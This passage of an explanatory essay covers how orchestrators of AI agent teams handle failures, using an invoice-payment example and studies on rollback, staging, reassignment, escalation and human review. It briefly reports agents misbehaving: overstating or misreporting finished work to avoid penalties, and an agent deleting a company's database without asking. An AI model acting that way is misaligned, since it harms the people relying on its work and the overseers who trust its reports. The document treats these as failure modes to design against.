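| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight problem is the best test of compensation, because an agent can succeed only by canceling the first two bookings. RAC did better than the other methods but still failed once. When Perera and colleagues repeated the test with the stronger GPT-5.4, all four methods failed every time. There were too few attempts to tell whether RAC has a real advantage on this problem, but it doesn't guarantee success.

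SagaLLM's main weakness was replanning. When Perera and colleagues ran it on the second problem without the usual limits, it made ten new plans, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up. If the bookings had been real, the cancellation fees could easily have exceeded the cost of the original failure. This comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM because Perera and colleagues had to modify its code to make it work.

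RAC would have its own problems with the payment run. It always rolls back everything, so if payment 121 failed permanently, it would try to reverse 120 payments, nearly all of them correct. It also treats a tool as having no side effects when it finds no compensation for that tool. If the payment service had no refund function, RAC could finish its rollback without reversing any payments. Perera and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They chose the second deliberately, because raising an error for every tool without a compensation would interrupt harmless actions such as printing text.

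A more selective rollback would require knowing which results depend on the mistake. Mraz and colleagues propose that the orchestrator record everything each task reads and writes. It could then undo the failed task's changes, along with any tasks that used them, and leave the rest alone. In the invoice run, a wrong register entry for Harlow would affect only the steps that read that entry. The proposal is for future systems and would be hard to apply fully, because an agent's dependencies often emerge only as it works.

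### Holding actions back until someone has checked them

Holding back a payment is much easier than getting it refunded. In staging, the harness records an agent's proposed action but carries it out only after it passes a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for a whole task at once.

Cordon saves changes to local files in a separate copy, called shadow state, that only the agent can see and use. It holds emails, payments and other outside actions in an outbox until they are released. Each item includes the recipient, the content, a record of the information it came from, and an idempotency key.

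When the agent finishes, Cordon checks all the changes together against what the user wants, what the agent has permission to do, and the organization's policies. If they pass, it applies the file changes and releases the outside actions. If not, it discards the shadow copy and cancels everything in the outbox.

Checking the steps together can reveal problems that checking each one alone would miss. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while investigating a system outage, reads logs containing a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message for its colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both routine, but this message could reveal information derived from the key.

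Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. Without protection, all 45 actions took effect. Safeguards modeled on existing methods, such as checking each tool call or filtering the agent's output, prevented 14, and Cordon prevented all 45. In one workflow, a cleanup command would have deleted many files in a folder where the agent had permission to work. Cordon counted the deletions before any took effect and stopped the command because there were too many.

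Cordon can miss mistakes despite its perfect score. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon checks for, and a payment to the wrong account would go through if it broke no rule. Agents did about as well on ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it, so it didn't achieve its score by blocking everything.

Staging has two other limits. First, an outbox can't recall an action after releasing it, so a wrong payment that has gone out still needs a refund. If the run crashes while Cordon is releasing the payments, though, the outbox can show which ones have gone out and which are still waiting, which makes it clear where to resume. Cordon also won't resend a payment it has already dispatched unless it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

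The second is that a staged action doesn't produce a real result. If the confirmation email has to include the bank's reference number, the worker can't finish writing it until the bank has made the payment, so the orchestrator has to release the payments first and prepare the emails afterwards.

Outside services could make some of this easier by accepting tentative actions, as Mraz and colleagues suggest. These actions take effect only when the orchestrator confirms them. A bank could accept all 200 payments, report any closed accounts, and wait for confirmation before moving any money. The bank would need to decide how long to wait, because an orchestrator that crashed might never confirm or cancel.

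### Reversible steps first, irreversible steps last

An orchestrator should do the reversible steps first, check the results, and then do the irreversible steps together. It can do this without special staging software.

In the invoice run, this means reading, matching and checking all 200 invoices before paying any of them. If the orchestrator discovers during these steps that the supplier register is a month out of date, it only has to repeat some lookups. If it instead takes one invoice at a time from reading to payment and discovers the problem at invoice 121, it has already made 120 payments using old information.

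Suppose an agent is booking a trip that requires both a nonrefundable €400 flight and a hotel with free cancellation, and there is a 10 percent chance that the hotel is full. If the agent books the flight first, the expected loss is €40. If it books the hotel first, it loses nothing, because it can cancel the hotel for free if the flight is unavailable.

Another useful rule is to start with the steps most likely to fail, since there will be less to undo if they do. The two rules conflict when the riskiest step is also irreversible, such as buying the last seat on a flight. If the airline will hold the seat for a few hours, the agent can reserve it, book the hotel, and then pay. If not, the agent has to decide whether losing the seat would be worse than paying for a ticket it can't use.

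The irreversible steps should come after the checks, but early enough to leave time for delays. If the orchestrator begins paying at 16:58, even a short bank outage will make it miss the 17:00 deadline. It should aim to finish checking by about 16:00, then pay the suppliers, and send each confirmation email only after the bank has confirmed the payment.

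## Reassigning the subtask to another worker

Suppose the bank-details worker has failed twice on a difficult batch of suppliers, and another worker is free. The orchestrator could reassign the batch, but the handover takes time, the first worker may still be running, and the second may fail for the same reason.

### When to switch

Say the first worker takes 10 minutes per attempt and succeeds 20 percent of the time. The second takes 20 minutes and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the handover takes 5 minutes. If every attempt has the same chance of success p, a worker needs 1/p attempts on average. With c for the cost of an attempt and s for the cost of the handover, the expected costs are

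persisting: c₁/p₁ = 10/0.2 = 50 minutes

switching: s + c₂/p₂ = 5 + 20/0.8 = 30 minutes

So the orchestrator should switch, even though the second worker is slower. It should ignore the time the first worker has already spent, but c₂ should include any finished work the second worker would have to repeat. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator repeat this kind of comparison throughout the task as it learns more about each worker, and include the work that a switch would waste.

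A deadline can change whether the orchestrator should reassign the subtask. With 40 minutes left, the first worker has time for four attempts and a 59 percent chance of finishing, while the second has time for one attempt and an 80 percent chance. With 20 minutes left, the second worker can't finish at all, so the orchestrator should stay with the first, which still has a 36 percent chance.

The formula is misleading if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the first worker's problem is equally likely to be temporary, in which case each attempt has a 40 percent chance of success, or permanent, in which case the worker can never do this batch. The first attempt still has a 20 percent chance of success. But each failure makes it more likely that the problem is permanent, so the chance falls to 15 percent on the second attempt, 11 percent on the third and 7 percent on the fourth. The expected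 time isn't 50 minutes either, because there is a 50 percent chance that the worker would never finish.

The second worker's 80 percent may be wrong too. The orchestrator needs that worker's success rate on batches that the first has failed, which may be much lower than its rate on ordinary batches. If the batch is hard because the supplier register lacks the entries, the second worker's chance of success might be only 20 percent, and switching would take 105 minutes on average, compared with 50 for persisting. Switching is faster only if the second worker's chance is above 44 percent.

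### Shutting out the first worker

A worker that has stopped responding may start again. To prevent two workers from doing the same job, a delegator can grant a lease, an exclusive right to do a piece of work that expires after a set time. The expiry means that a crashed worker can't block the job forever. But a lease alone doesn't prevent a double payment:

1. At 15:00, the orchestrator gives worker A a ten-minute lease to pay invoice 4471.
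2. At 15:02, A checks the bank's list of payments and sees that the invoice is unpaid. Then the computer running A freezes.
3. At 15:10, the lease expires, and the orchestrator gives the invoice to worker B.
4. At 15:11, B checks the list, finds no payment, and pays Harlow Limited €4,000.
5. At 15:14, A's computer recovers. A continues from where it was, with a record that the invoice is unpaid, and pays Harlow another €4,000.

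Telling A to stop wouldn't have helped, because a frozen worker can't read messages. It also isn't enough for A to check its lease just before paying, because a program can freeze between the check and the action, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2016) points out. The request can also get stuck in the network, and he mentions an incident at the software company GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

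Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up every time a worker acquires the lease. A gets number 33 and B gets 34, and each worker attaches its number to every request. Once the bank has processed a request with number 34, it refuses any request with a lower number, so A's late payment fails. The outside service has to do this check because A doesn't detect that it is late. Kleppmann was criticizing a locking method called Redlock, whose author published a rebuttal, but a frozen worker can cause this problem even with a perfect lock. The open-source data store etcd comes with two small programs that reproduce the problem and the fix.

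Fencing tokens alone can still let an invoice be paid twice. If A's late request arrives just before B's, the bank hasn't received token 34 yet, so it accepts both. B should therefore register its token with the bank before doing anything else. From then on the bank refuses A's requests, and B can check an up-to-date list of payments and pay only if invoice 4471 isn't on it. An idempotency key made from the invoice number would also prevent this duplicate.

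Keys don't help when the two workers make different changes. Suppose B corrects Harlow's account number in the supplier register, and then A resumes and writes the old number back. The changes have different keys, so the register would accept both. The fencing token shows that A's change is out of date.

Many banks and email services probably have no way to check a customer's tokens. The company can instead run a small program that holds the only login to the bank and rejects payments with old tokens. This program can't recall a payment it has already passed on, so it should notify B of any that A sent.

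Another option is to wait before granting the lease again, in the hope that any late requests arrive first. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes Google's Chubby, which offers both this delay and a form of fencing token. The delay works with services that can't check tokens, but it fails if a request arrives after the delay ends.

The first worker may also have passed part of the job to subagents, which can keep working after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving workers access to sensitive services only during the task, and canceling that access along the whole chain of delegation when something goes wrong.

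None of this is necessary if a duplicate only wastes effort. For example, two workers can read the same invoice at the same time without harm.

### Starting a backup without stopping the first worker

For harmless steps like this, a delegator can start a second worker and use whichever result arrives first. *MapReduce* (Dean and Ghemawat, 2004) describes how Google did this in a system that splits a computation into thousands of small tasks. A central program called the master assigns the tasks to many machines. When the job is nearly finished, the master starts backup copies of all the tasks still in progress, and it marks each task as complete when either the original or the backup finishes.

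The purpose is to avoid waiting for a few very slow machines. Dean and Ghemawat mention disks whose reading speed had dropped from 30 megabytes per second to 1, and a bug that made some machines over a hundred times slower. They measured the effect of backups by sorting about a terabyte of data:

| Sorting run | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with backups | 891 seconds | |
| Backups switched off | 1,283 seconds | +44% |
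| 200 of 1,746 workers killed, with backups | 933 seconds | +5% |

Without backups, all but five of the 4,000 final tasks had finished after 960 seconds, and the last five took another 300. A few slow workers therefore caused a longer delay than the sudden loss of more than a tenth of all workers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Dean and Ghemawat killed only the programs, and replacements started immediately on the same machines. Losing the machines too would presumably have caused a longer delay. Backups typically increased computing resource use by no more than a few percent.

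Running a task twice is safe in MapReduce because each copy writes its output to a private temporary file. When a worker finishes one of the final tasks, it renames this file to the official output file in a single step, so the official file contains the output of only one copy. If a task has other side effects, the programmer has to make them safe to repeat.

Google's engineers later applied the same idea to requests that take a fraction of a second. In a hedged request, a program sends a request to one server and, if it gets no answer after a short delay, sends the same request to another. In one test, a program had to collect 1,000 values from 100 servers. The slowest 0.1 percent of attempts took at least 1.8 seconds. Sending a second request after 10 milliseconds without an answer cut that figure to 74 milliseconds and increased the number of requests by only 2 percent.

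The invoice run could use hedging for its lookups. Suppose again that 95 percent of lookups finish within 30 seconds and 99 percent within two minutes. If the worker sends 200 lookups at once, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one takes longer than two minutes. Sending a second request for each lookup still unfinished after 30 seconds would add only about 10 lookups, and would avoid most of the long waits unless both requests are slow for the same reason. If the whole register is overloaded, the extra lookups will make it slower.

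But the payment worker must not hedge a payment, because both requests could go through before either is canceled, and the company would pay twice.

Backups also raise a problem for agents, because their outputs can vary. When a MapReduce task always gives the same output for the same input, it doesn't matter which copy finishes first. Dean and Ghemawat warn that if the output varies, later tasks may use results from different copies of the same earlier task. Two agents asked to check the same suppliers may well return slightly different lists. If the payment worker uses one and the email worker uses the other, Harlow could get an email confirming a payment to the wrong account. Because the fastest agent isn't necessarily the most accurate, the orchestrator should accept the first list that passes its checks, save it as the official version and have every later step use it.

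### Substitutes that fail in the same way

Reassignment works best if the second worker's failures are independent of the first's. Software engineers once hoped to get this independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority's answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

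Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 percent of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. Each common fault that Knight and Leveson had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities, so choosing someone from a different school wouldn't have avoided them. Perhaps some parts of a problem are harder, and different people make the same mistakes on them.

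Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result covered a single small problem and showed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail.

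The high cost of writing several versions also limited the method's use. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with the idea again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But language models make similar mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

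| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Switching to another company's model reduced shared errors only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often on HELM, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face, than two models from different companies. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing one strong model with another may therefore provide less variety than expected, even if the two come from different companies.

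Restarting the same model with a different prompt may provide even less variety. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the code a model writes is less varied than the code it learned from, and that changing the prompt or randomness setting doesn't solve this.

To use the switching formula, a delegator needs p₂, which is how often the second model is right when the first is wrong. The figures above show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so they don't give p₂ directly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) allows a rough estimate. The best model was right on 90.5 percent of multiple-choice questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. So when the best model was wrong, at least one other model was right about 83 percent of the time, although a few of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

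After reassigning a subtask, the orchestrator still has to decide which model to believe. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, fewer than the best model alone. An orchestrator that can check answers against the supplier register can try one worker after another until an answer passes. Without such a check, it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

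The best substitute differs from the first worker in whatever caused the failure. If the first worker lost track of a long list, an ordinary program that compares two columns may be better than any model. If the supplier register itself is wrong, the subtask may need to go to a person who can call the supplier.

It is also sensible to test the second worker on a few cases with known answers before giving it the whole batch. If it fails in the same place as the first worker, the problem is probably in the task, and trying a third or fourth worker may not bring a result any closer. For this situation, MapReduce has an optional setting that makes the next worker skip a record that has crashed a task more than once. Skipping a record may be acceptable when compiling statistics from millions of web pages, but the invoice run would have to report the skipped invoice as unpaid.

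### Orchestrators, auctions and backup clauses

The simplest way to find a substitute is to have the orchestrator pick one. It has the whole plan and a record of which workers are free, and it can cancel the first assignment before making the second. Tomašev and colleagues point out two weaknesses: reassignment stops if the orchestrator crashes, and a single orchestrator can track only so many workers.

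The alternative is an auction. In the Contract Net Protocol (1980), an agent announces a task, other agents bid according to what they can do, and the announcing agent chooses among the bids. Tomašev and colleagues would auction a failed task again and could make the agent that gave up pay any increase in price. For example, if worker A took on checking the bank details for €10 and then gave up, and the cheapest new bid is €16, A would owe the €6 difference.

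This penalty discourages workers from promising too much, but it also gives them a reason to hide failures. A worker that faces a fine for giving up may submit an incomplete list and claim it is finished. Agents already overstate what they have done, so an auction with penalties needs an independent test of the result. Bids are also unreliable if agents are overconfident about their abilities. A record of past results would help, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks.

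A faster method is to name a substitute before the work begins. Tomašev and colleagues describe a version in which the contract names a backup agent and its payment. If the first agent doesn't submit proof of its progress by a set time, software gives the task to the backup. The proof can be cryptographic, so the agent can show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the underlying data. The invoice run could use a simpler rule, in which the backup takes over the rest if the bank-details worker hasn't returned at least 100 valid rows by 14:30.

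The backup has to be available when needed, which may mean paying it to be on standby. If many delegators choose the same backup, a failure at one large provider could send that backup more work than it can handle. Tomašev and colleagues warn that failures become more correlated when delegators rely on too few different workers.

Google's use of MapReduce is strong practical evidence for the central arrangement. In August 2004, Google ran 29,423 MapReduce jobs, which averaged 157 machines and 1.2 worker deaths each. MapReduce also had the main weakness of central control, because if the master failed, the job stopped and someone had to restart it. Dean and Ghemawat considered this acceptable because one particular machine rarely fails. But MapReduce tasks were ordinary programs with clear outputs, so this success doesn't show that an orchestrator can judge which agent is best at an ambiguous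 task.

Tomašev and colleagues don't test auctions or backup clauses. Auctions may become useful when thousands of agents from different companies offer similar services, but the invoice run has only a few workers and a 17:00 deadline. An orchestrator with a named backup for each important step is probably enough.

### What the second worker needs to know

Suppose worker A was paying the invoices and stopped after number 121. Worker B needs a short handover note:

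| Part of the note | Example |
|---|---|
| Task and limits | Pay invoices 121 to 200 by 17:00, using fencing token 34 |
| Facts with their sources | Harlow's account number comes from the supplier register, read at 14:20 |
| Effects already released | The bank has confirmed payments 1 to 120; payment 121 went out at 15:58 with no reply |
| Attempts made | Two status requests for payment 121 timed out |
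| Open doubts | Invoice 163 may be a copy of invoice 88, and nobody has checked |

Without the entry about payment 121, B would see only that A had completed 120 payments and would probably send number 121 again. The note should also include that payment's original idempotency key, in case B has to repeat the request.

A full transcript of A's work leaves nothing out, so it exposes B to A's mistakes and the reasoning that made them seem plausible. If A misread an account number early on and then wrote "account verified" several times, B may accept the number without checking the invoice. B would then be in much the same position as an agent that makes a new plan from the same notes.

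Sources make these mistakes easier to find. If the note gives the register as the source of an account number, B can check the number there. If it gives no source, B should treat the number as unverified. For important facts, the orchestrator could hold back A's answer until B has worked out its own.

A short note can distort or omit something that later matters, so it makes sense to give B the note first and keep the transcript available for specific questions. The rewinding experiments by Zhuang and colleagues offer some indirect support for starting with the note, since short notes helped the agents. But those agents wrote the notes for themselves, which may be easier than writing for a different worker.

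A crashed worker can't write a handover note, so the harness should update the note as the work proceeds. It should list the released payments from its own log, because the worker's account may be wrong. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes each agent's own state from a system-wide record of task progress, shared results, available agents and past failures. If the company stores such a record outside the workers, B can take over even if A's computer never recovers.

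### Checking the second worker's result

The orchestrator should apply the same test to the second worker's result as it would have applied to the first's, even when time is short, because the first worker's failure shows that the subtask is hard enough to make a worker fail.

If a language model does the checking, its own abilities affect the result. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, counting another model's answer as right if it matched the judge's. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. They underrated more accurate models, since a judge that has the wrong answer will reject the right one. So if the orchestrator moves a task to a stronger model and has a weaker one check it, some of the rejections may be wrong. Comparing the answer with the supplier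 register avoids both problems if the register is correct.

The first worker may also deliver its result after the second has finished. MapReduce ignores a repeated completion message, which is reasonable when both copies produce the same output. With agents, comparing the two results is worthwhile if the step had no side effects. If A's late list of account numbers differs from B's for three suppliers, the orchestrator should hold those three payments until someone has checked them. Even if the lists agree, both may be wrong.

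## Escalating up the chain and to a human

If a second worker fails on the same batch of suppliers, the orchestrator could try a third. If the batch needs information or authority that no worker has, the orchestrator should escalate to another program or to a person. Programs can respond within milliseconds and handle thousands of requests, while the treasury officer can handle only a few an hour.

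### Supervisors that give up

A standard method for escalation between programs comes from Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed in the 1980s for telephone exchanges. An Erlang system consists of many small processes. Some do the work, while others, called supervisors, start the processes below them and restart any that crash. Supervisors have supervisors of their own, so the system forms a tree.

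Each supervisor has a restart limit, which by default is one restart in any five seconds. If another crash takes it over the limit, the supervisor stops every process below it and then itself. The supervisor one level up treats this as a crash and restarts the whole branch, or stops in the same way if it has reached its own limit. A temporary fault usually disappears after one restart at the bottom, while a persistent fault moves up the tree until a supervisor restarts a large enough part to clear it or the whole application stops.

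The designer also chooses whether each supervisor restarts only the process that crashed, all the processes it supervises, or the crashed process and every process that started after it. The last option suits work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In the invoice run, if the reading worker misreads a batch, the matching and bank-details workers need to redo that batch too.

An orchestrator could use a similar rule, for example by allowing two failures on a batch within 20 minutes and then passing the batch to the finance manager. Agents often return wrong results without crashing, so the orchestrator should also count failed checks and missed deadlines. It should count failures per batch, not per worker, because otherwise each reassignment would reset the count. The batch also needs one limit for the whole chain. If two levels each allow three restarts, a worker can make 16 attempts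 before the upper level escalates the problem.

A higher supervisor in Erlang can restart more processes than a lower one, but it is no better at diagnosing the fault. In a chain of agents, escalation helps if the next level has something that the level below lacks. For example, if only the treasury officer may correct Harlow Limited's entry in the supplier register, sending the problem through two more agents only adds delay. The orchestrator should identify in advance who can resolve each kind of problem and escalate directly to that person. It should also forward the original evidence, because each agent that summarizes the problem may distort it.

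Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, which are fixed points in a delegation chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human at the top to renew its authority. The second option is clear enough, but the first is harder to apply because an AI agent can't pay for a lost €4,000. A company would have to agree to pay on its behalf.

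They also want agents to escalate some requests that break no rule but seem ambiguous in context. If the payment worker receives the finance manager's instruction to "pay everything in the folder" and the folder contains two copies of one invoice, the worker should ask before paying both. Nothing has failed yet, so a rule that only counts failures would not prompt the worker to ask.

### When a review is worth its cost

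Asking a human about every payment would defeat the purpose of delegating. A simple rule compares the expected cost of going ahead with the expected cost of asking. Let pₐ be the chance of a wrong result without review and pₕ the chance with review. L is the loss from a wrong result, c is the cost of the reviewer's time, and d is the cost of the delay. Going ahead costs pₐL on average, and asking costs pₕL + c + d. So the orchestrator should escalate when

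(pₐ − pₕ) × L > c + d.

Suppose 5 percent of payments are wrong without review and 1 percent with it, and each review costs €15 of the officer's time and €5 in delay. Spending that €20 is worthwhile for a €2,000 invoice, where review prevents an expected loss of €80, but not for a €100 invoice, where it prevents only €4. Review breaks even for an invoice of €500.

L can be smaller or larger than the amount on the invoice. If a long-standing supplier would return a mistaken payment, the loss may be just a bank fee and some correspondence. A payment to a fraudster can lead to further fraud. The rule doesn't apply when an agent lacks permission to act. A worker that isn't allowed to edit the supplier register has to ask, even if a review would cost more than the likely loss.

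### How confidence can mislead the rule

The orchestrator needs a value of pₐ for each invoice and could get it from the agent's own confidence. An agent is well calibrated if it is wrong about 5 percent of the time when it claims to be 95 percent sure. If the agent in this example says 99 percent when it should say 95, the orchestrator would take pₐ to be 1 percent, the same as pₕ, and would never ask for a review.

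An agent whose error estimates are right on average can still mislead the orchestrator. Suppose the agent reports a 5 percent chance of error for every invoice, but the real chance is 1 percent on 180 easy invoices and 41 percent on 20 smudged ones, which also averages 5 percent. The orchestrator would send an easy €2,000 invoice for review, although in this example reviewing it would make no difference. It would pay a smudged €400 invoice without review, although a review would prevent an expected loss of €160.

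A delegator can correct an agent's steady overconfidence by comparing its past claims with its past results, but not if the agent is equally confident when it is right and when it is wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much this matters on 750 clinical audits. Each of 16 AI systems read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence. They tested a policy under which a human would review every answer below a confidence threshold. They set each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

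Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the right answer in 72.8 percent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. Reaching a target of 76 percent required human review of 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's answers, but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60 percent, counting ties as half.

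Both review rates seem high for such a small improvement, partly because Chatrath and colleagues set each threshold to reach 81 percent on the first half of the cases, so that the system would still meet the target on new ones. Choosing answers at random would have required reviewing almost half of them to reach 81 percent with either system. Choosing by the model's confidence reduced the number of reviews modestly for GPT-5.4 and much more for Sonnet 5.

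Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values across its answers, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a human. Coarse confidence values also make the comparison between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 less certain. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax's M3 and was equally accurate, but it needed almost twice as much review because the nearest available threshold was far stricter than necessary.

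A more serious limitation is that no human reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 80.5 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 with reviewers who were right 67.7 percent of the time. Real reviewers might fall below these levels because the cases they receive are probably harder than average.

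### One reviewer and a queue

The cost of delay, d, depends on how many other cases are waiting. Suppose the treasury officer takes 10 minutes per case on average and so can handle six an hour. A queue can form even if only about five cases arrive an hour, because they arrive irregularly and the officer can't save idle time from quiet periods for busy ones.

The simplest model of this is called M/M/1. It assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate, that review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and that one reviewer takes the cases in order. It also assumes that no case leaves the queue and that the queue has been running long enough to settle down. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, the average wait before a review starts is

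λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours.

With μ = 6, this gives:

| Cases per hour | Share of time the officer is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 110 minutes |

Going from 4 to 5.5 cases an hour increases the officer's work by less than 40 percent but makes the wait more than five times as long. If every review took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply. At 5.5 cases an hour, adding a second officer to the same queue would cut the average wait from 110 minutes to under three.

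The model is only a rough guide to the invoice run, because the run lasts one afternoon and may produce many cases at once. If a checking agent raises 28 alarms at 15:00, as in the earlier example, the officer can review only 12 of them by 17:00. The orchestrator should rank the cases by the expected loss a review would prevent per minute of the officer's time, not by order of arrival.

It should also raise the threshold as the queue grows. If a payment will miss its deadline while waiting for review, d includes the late fee. The formula doesn't count the delay that each new case causes for the cases behind it in the queue.

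Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem, alarm fatigue. If an orchestrator asks for approval too often, the reviewer may start approving requests without reading them. They suggest letting routine steps proceed without interruption and demanding more from the reviewer, such as a written reason, only when a step is uncertain or unusual. Otherwise the officer may be formally responsible for payments they have little real control over.

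### A queue of robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused this kind of overload at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage affected nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before it moves.

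The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars had to wait for a reply, which added to the congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. The power cut broke the M/M/1 assumption that cases arrive independently, because one event led many cars to ask for confirmation at about the same time. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so remote staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That would be difficult if staff treated each car as a separate case.

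Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Waymo's account is broadly consistent with this but puts more emphasis on the scale of the outage. It doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays.

Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue in the next outage. It may also remove a useful check, and Waymo hasn't said how often the remote workers disagreed with the cars' decisions.

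An orchestrator can ask fewer questions without giving up the check by grouping those with the same cause. If the supplier register goes offline, it should send the treasury officer one question instead of 200 requests about unverified accounts. It might ask whether the workers may use last night's copy of the register for suppliers whose details haven't changed in a year.

### Whether agents ask

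Escalation also depends on agents recognizing when they need help. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so it seems to have some awareness of its own uncertainty.

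The agent stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It also stopped to request missing credentials or access (12 percent) and to request approval before an action (11 percent). People interrupted the agent most often to supply technical context or a correction.

How often an agent asks questions doesn't show whether it asks the right ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and Claude itself classified the reasons. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also ran on a Claude model, in different software, and it didn't ask for credentials when it needed them. Agents may also fail to ask because they already have what looks like an answer, such as the out-of-date check that agents relied on in Li's experiments.

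A delegator can require approval for certain actions instead of relying on the agent's judgement. This may take little human time, because few actions are irreversible. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, Claude judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible. The proportion would be much higher in the invoice run, where three of the six steps have side effects, but the officer could approve a list of payments together.

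People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That may be a better use of attention, but the data don't measure how many mistakes either group missed.

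### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

In the escalation rule, pₕ is the chance of a wrong result after review. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) that this chance can be much higher than a delegator might hope. They asked 36 people who knew Python to each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The participants had been told that these checks covered only basic functions.

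They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39 percent). In 79 percent of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code was right as 4 or 5 out of 5.

The participants weren't careless. In most tasks they checked more than they had to, but many of the checks couldn't have revealed the defect:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
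| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

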